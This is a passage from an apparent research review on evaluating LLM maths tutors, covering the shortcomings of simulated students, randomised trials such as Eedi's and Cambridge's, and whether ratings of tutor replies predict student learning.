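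An exact match is a strict test, since a simulated student can make a different error and still be realistic. It is a more serious problem that simulated students answer correctly too often, because this affects the whole simulated class. Smaller models trained on real dialogues came closer to students' style and behaviour, but they also reproduced fewer than one in ten errors.

Newer models and more information have not solved this. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a real student's earlier answers and conversations. GPT-5.4 matched the type of turn the student took next, such as answering or asking for information, in about half of cases. A much smaller Llama model trained on data from real students reached 64%.

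A simulated student may also abandon its mistake too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models drop the misconception at any sign of correction and solve the problem with their own knowledge. A real student who believes that two numbers in a story always call for addition needs more than "Not quite" to give up that belief. Other papers describe a slower change. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses simulated beginners that turn into experts, and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulated student with strong symptoms of ADHD may become more focused and compliant during a conversation without having learned anything.

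TutorMoments had the same problem. Its simulated student could read the entire original transcript, partly so that it would keep its misconceptions, but in trial runs it still learned more easily than a real student would. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored only the tutor's actions and treated the simulated student as a placeholder.

These flaws favour some tutors over others. If the simulated student drops its mistake after any correction, a tutor that only says "Not quite" can score as well as one that finds the cause. If the student never gets bored or leaves, a tutor can keep asking questions without lowering its score. Success@*k* is therefore probably too high for vague tutors and for those that withhold too much. It can also be too low, since a simulated student strictly instructed to stay confused may resist an explanation that would help a child.

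Training tutors on simulated students makes the problem worse. Adak and colleagues point out that the same simulated conversations may be used both to train a tutor and to test it. The tutor could then learn to handle artificial errors and score well for doing so.

Some of this bias is easy to measure. MathDial's script gives no help with the problem, yet a quarter of the simulated students still reached the right answer, so only success above 25% can be credited to the tutor's help. Researchers could add a second script that always replies "Not quite, try again" and a third that corrects a mistake the student hasn't made. If simulated students recover as often with these scripts as with a real tutor, the simulation can't measure how well a tutor diagnoses mistakes.

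## Whether good ratings mean that students learn

Ratings of a tutor's replies are useful to a school only if highly rated replies help students learn to do more by themselves. Researchers have seldom checked whether they do.

### The steps between a reply and learning

In the pencil problem, a rater might give a high score to the tutor's reply, "What does your 15 count?" The student may or may not then correct the addition, and a week later works on the bags of marbles problem alone. The rating predicts learning only if the reply improves what the student does next and that improvement carries over to the later problem.

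To test the first link, researchers need ratings of the replies and a record of how each student responded. They should also choose at random which reply a student gets. Otherwise, students who explain their working clearly may receive better replies and also give better answers, without the replies causing the better answers. To test the second link, researchers need to test students without the tutor and compare them with a group that spent the same time on other practice. Measuring retention also requires a delay before the test, and measuring transfer requires problems of a kind the students haven't practised.

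Adak and colleagues sort the evidence into five levels, from lowest to highest: the tutor's components or single replies, the quality of its teaching, effects on the task or interaction, learning in real students, and transfer or retention. Studies at higher levels can support stronger claims about learners, but a careful rating study may still be better research than a weak trial. Few studies in their survey reach the top two levels. They conclude that LLM tutors can teach, but that the gains depend on how the teaching is structured, how engaged students are, what the tutor is compared with, and when students are tested.

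Even good evidence for both links doesn't guarantee that ratings predict learning. If *r*₁ is the correlation between a reply's rating and the student's next answer, and *r*₂ the correlation between that answer and a later test, then the correlation between the rating and the test can lie anywhere in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

With *r*₁ = 0.5 and *r*₂ = 0.3, the correlation between the rating and the test can be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. If the rating is related to the test only through the next answer, the correlation is 0.15. But a reply can also affect the test in other ways, for example by giving away reasoning that the student needed to practise, so researchers have to measure ratings and later learning together.

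### Success on the next question

Trials most consistently find a benefit right after the tutor helps. Eedi, a British company with a maths practice platform, has run two such trials with Google DeepMind. The first, in May and June 2025, randomly assigned 165 students aged 13 to 15 in each session to receive help from a human tutor, Google's tutoring model LearnLM or prewritten hints. Success rates on later, harder topics were 66% after LearnLM, 61% after human tutoring and 56% after hints, according to *Research Notes* from the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford education research group.

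The trial tested a supervised AI. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages and approved 76.4% of them with little or no editing. In *Launched*, Eedi calls these findings "signposts, not conclusions".

The second trial ran from April to July 2026 with 1,179 students in ten UK schools. Students practised for one lesson a week and kept the same type of help throughout: standard exercises and videos, an expert human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor that also received a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits. According to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), students who had made a mistake answered similar follow-up questions correctly 56% to 58% of the time after any kind of tutoring, and 43% after the standard exercises and videos. The AI had outperformed human tutors in the first trial but did not in this one, and giving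 it the summary made little difference.

A larger American trial found a similar immediate benefit. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students on a maths practice platform to support with or without AI. After a mistake, students with AI support were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, though they spent longer on each question where they received this support.

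Cambridge University Press & Assessment describes the AI maths teaching in its study as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*). Tes, which covered the study on 1 December, adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback (*AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026).

A University of Cambridge trial in the news that week, possibly the same study, gives more detail. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both the AI and the teachers gave hints and withheld answers. *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), in the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报, reports that students with a teacher solved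 the most problems, based on data from 149 students. The result covers only problems solved during the exercise, so it doesn't show which group could solve more a week later.

### Tests without the tutor

The second Eedi trial also tested whether the immediate gains led to better general maths scores. Students took Star Maths, a standardised test, before and after the ten weeks. Among the 916 who took it both times, students with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with standard exercises, and students with a human tutor scored slightly lower.

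This result doesn't show that tutoring had no effect. Ten weekly sessions of 30 to 35 minutes amount to less than six hours, and the test covers much more maths than the students practised. The trial could also have missed a small gain. With 916 students divided evenly among four groups, the 95% margin for comparing two groups is about 0.18 standard deviations. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first test reduces it to about 0.11. Yet Eedi gives 0.10 as the typical effect in education trials. (The company's own figure of 0.30 after two years comes from a trial of its practice platform, not of the AI tutor.)

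Oreopoulos and colleagues' trial was larger and used a test closer to what students had practised, but its gains were also uncertain. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This rule alone did not improve later test results. Combined with AI support, it produced marginally significant gains, mostly on the material from one practised exercise.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 52 randomised and similar studies of generative AI. The table shows six of the trials it describes. Some tested other kinds of AI support, such as an interactive textbook or a coding assistant.

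| Subject | Students | Comparison | Result without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, over five months | 770 Taiwanese high school students | The same AI tutor, with an adaptive or a fixed order of problems | 0.15 standard deviations higher with the adaptive order |
| A principle of multimedia learning | 199 US college students | GPT-5 feedback, with answers at once or after encouragement and hints | Higher with answers at once |
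| An unfamiliar technical topic | 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI or traditional resources | Higher knowledge scores with AI, immediately and a week later |
| Neuroscience | 58 US high school students | Interactive AI textbook or ordinary digital textbook | Higher with AI, immediately and three to seven days later |
| Analysis of physics data | 50 German student teachers | GPT-4o chatbot or Excel | No significant difference |
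| Programming | 22 students at a US university | Coding assistant or human partner | No gain from the assistant about a week later |

In the Python trial, the two groups used the same tutor but learned different amounts, so raters who read only the tutor's replies would have had little reason to expect the difference. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered for the course and that many were highly motivated, so the adaptive order might help less in an ordinary class.

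The GPT-5 trial by Cao and colleagues most directly challenges common rating schemes. One version of the feedback gave encouragement, prompts and hints before the answer, an approach that would score well on most tutoring rubrics. Students who received it found it more encouraging and reported more independence and mental effort, but they scored lower on the test than students who immediately received the answer with an explanation.

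An earlier trial in Turkish high schools found the reverse. Students who practised with a hint-based tutor had better exam results than those who used a general chatbot. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers supplied the guidance in the Turkish tutor, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own hints. If this explains the difference, evaluators need to check what a hint contains as well as whether the tutor gave one before the answer. But the participants also differed, since Cao and colleagues recruited college students online. Neither trial separates these two explanations.

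*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with 334 university students. The students prepared for an exam, with rewards for good results, using a textbook alone, an AI tutor available only after some independent reading, or an AI tutor available from the start.

An AI assistant at the University of Maryland had the opposite effect, with students' grades and engagement falling, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In autumn 2025, university researcher Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence that the assistant caused the decline than a comparison of users with non-users would be. But with only 30 professors,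 a few unusual classes could influence the result, and grades are less uniform than scores on a common test.

Liu's other study, also released in October 2026, covered 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who could use Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study did not randomly assign the amount of practice, so the regular users may have been more motivated. The two results could differ because the Maryland trial tested the effect of offering an assistant, while the Goblins study compared students by how much they used one. The tools and the students' ages could also account for some of the difference.

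Most evidence on retention covers a few days. Walker and colleagues found gains lasting from three days to a week, but no evidence on whether AI tools produce long-term learning.

### Engagement and effort

Learning has to be tested directly, because students can enjoy working with a tutor without learning more from it. In the trial with German student teachers, those who used the chatbot enjoyed the work more and considered it more effective, but they learned no more than the others. Adak and colleagues cite a similar result for the tutoring system Ruffle&Riley, which increased engagement but had no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

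The Cambridge trial examined effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to seek challenges separately, according to University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025). After the second round, students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort than students with a teacher, although those with a teacher solved more problems. Stress was reported by 19.2% of the AI group, 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. With 154 questionnaires, these shares correspond to 10 of 52, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50 students, so the difference between the AI and teacher groups is seven students. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to try hard problems afterwards.

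How much students use a tutor is another measure of engagement, but it doesn't measure what they learn. The share of students who count as engaged also depends on the threshold. In the Goblins study, half of the students solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used the website for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software.

### Ratings and learning in the same students

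Few studies measure both the quality of a tutor's replies and later learning in the same students. Lee and colleagues come closest, using course logs. They found that the average level of help barely improved predictions of scores on three exams taken without AI.

The level of help was only weakly related to what students did next (Cramér's V = 0.137, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). A model without the level of help explained 12% to 30% of the variation in exam scores. Adding the level of help raised this by only one to two percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

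This study can't settle whether ratings predict learning. The level of help is only one feature of a reply, and hardly any of the replies were hints. Students also chose what to ask, so differences in their questions could hide an effect of the replies.

Eedi's supervised trials could also provide evidence. Tutors approved, edited or rejected AI messages, and researchers could compare these judgments of quality with students' later answers. But students saw corrected messages instead of the faulty drafts, so the worst replies could not affect their learning. An analysis of the remaining replies would probably underestimate how much quality matters.

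A trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during a session, indirectly supports the idea that better replies help. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a study with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. Walker and colleagues report that the suggestions improved students' mastery, most for those whose tutors had less experience or lower ratings. This is what we would expect if the system brought weaker tutors' replies closer to an expert's. Adak and colleagues class the result as evidence about the task rather than a measured learning gain.

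### Why good replies may not produce learning

Raters may reward features that make little difference to learning, such as warmth or polished wording, and students can too. In one trial that Walker and colleagues describe, college students found AI feedback clearer, more specific and more motivating than prewritten comments from educators, but learned about as much from either.

A rater also sees only the replies a student received, and some students hardly use the tutor. Adak and colleagues cite a two-year school experiment in which access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* argues that the effect of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the quality of the software.

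Good tutoring also takes time. The 74 reports that the human-tutored students in the Eedi trial scored slightly lower on Star Maths, probably because they had covered less material in more depth. A rater judging a patient series of questions doesn't see the exercises the student never reached. Those exercises may help more on a broad test than a better understanding of one mistake.

Some help improves a student's current answer but weakens their later independent work, as when a tutor chooses the operation for them. Walker and colleagues describe a small Canadian trial in which beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the solution.

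The same reply can also affect students differently. In the second Eedi trial, both human and AI tutoring seemed to help girls on Star Maths and possibly set boys back. Differences between subgroups are often due to chance, so other trials need to confirm this difference. If it is real, an average rating of the replies would not reveal it.

### What ratings can do that trials can't

Ratings are quick and cheap to collect. A developer can have people score a few hundred replies before releasing a new version, but the second Eedi trial began in April and its results appeared in December. By then, developers may have replaced the model or rewritten its instructions, and repeating a trial for every change would be impractical.

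Reviewers can identify some faults without a trial. If a tutor rejects a student's correct Italian phrase, the reply is wrong however the student does on a later test. It would be hard to justify deliberately giving half of a class such replies to measure the harm. Reading the messages can also show that a fault is rare. Eedi reports that five messages in more than 3,000 conversations contained incorrect maths, mostly because the AI had misread an image.

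A trial of a whole tutor doesn't show which replies caused the result. The first Eedi trial compared LearnLM with human tutors, but supervisors edited some of LearnLM's messages. According to Eedi, 44.3% of the edits adjusted the pace when the AI's Socratic questions frustrated a student, and 19.5% softened the AI's tone. The students' scores alone can't show whether they benefited from the questions, the edits or both. If the tutor had done badly, the developers would have needed to read and label its replies to know what to change.

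The evidence therefore supports using ratings to reject a faulty tutor more than it supports using them to rank two sound ones. Avoiding false corrections is worthwhile even without further evidence, but slightly higher ratings for warmth or scaffolding may not mean that students learn more.

### A study that would link a criterion to learning

Larger trials are under way. In September 2026, Eedi began one with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to students directly and humans step in only when a conversation goes wrong. *Bridging the Gap*, a trial registration, describes a plan to replace Eedi's videos and exercises with AI dialogue. Both trials can show what a whole product adds, but testing a rating criterion requires comparing two tutors that differ mainly on that criterion.

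Suppose researchers want to know whether leaving students to choose the method improves learning. After the mistake in the pencil problem, one tutor would ask "What does your 15 count?" and the other would say "Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each. What do you get?" Both would use the same model, write messages of similar length and tone, and explain the solution after the same number of failed attempts. The study could then proceed as follows:

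1. Before the trial, teachers who don't know which tutor wrote which reply rate a sample from both. The replies should differ on room to think and score about the same on accuracy, clarity and tone.
2. The researchers randomly assign each student to one tutor for a whole term. Switching tutors after every question would make it impossible to attribute a later test score to either.
3. They record the next answer after each mistake, the time spent and the number of problems completed.
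4. Students take a test without the tutor at the end of term and another a month later. Both tests include familiar problems and new kinds.
5. Raters score a random sample of the replies each student received, without knowing the test results, to check that the tutors differed in use as they had in the first step.

The number of students depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. With *d* as that effect in standard deviations and ρ as the correlation between an initial test and the final one, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

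*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) / *d*².

For an effect of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.7, this gives about 800 students per group, or 200 for an effect of 0.20. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would increase these numbers, because students in one class share a teacher and tend to resemble each other.

If students with the first tutor did worse on the next question but better a month later, the trial would support the criterion and show that immediate success is a misleading measure of lasting learning. If teachers clearly preferred the first tutor's replies but both groups learned the same amount, the criterion would describe a teaching style but not predict whether it helps students learn. The criterion might still matter for younger students or in another subject.

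Testing whether ratings predict learning more generally would take a series of such trials. For each trial, researchers could compare the difference between the two tutors' ratings with the difference between their students' test scores. Medical researchers use a similar method to check whether a quick measurement, such as the size of a tumour, can stand in for survival. If larger differences in ratings reliably went with larger differences in learning, developers could use ratings to choose between new tutors without waiting a term for test scores.
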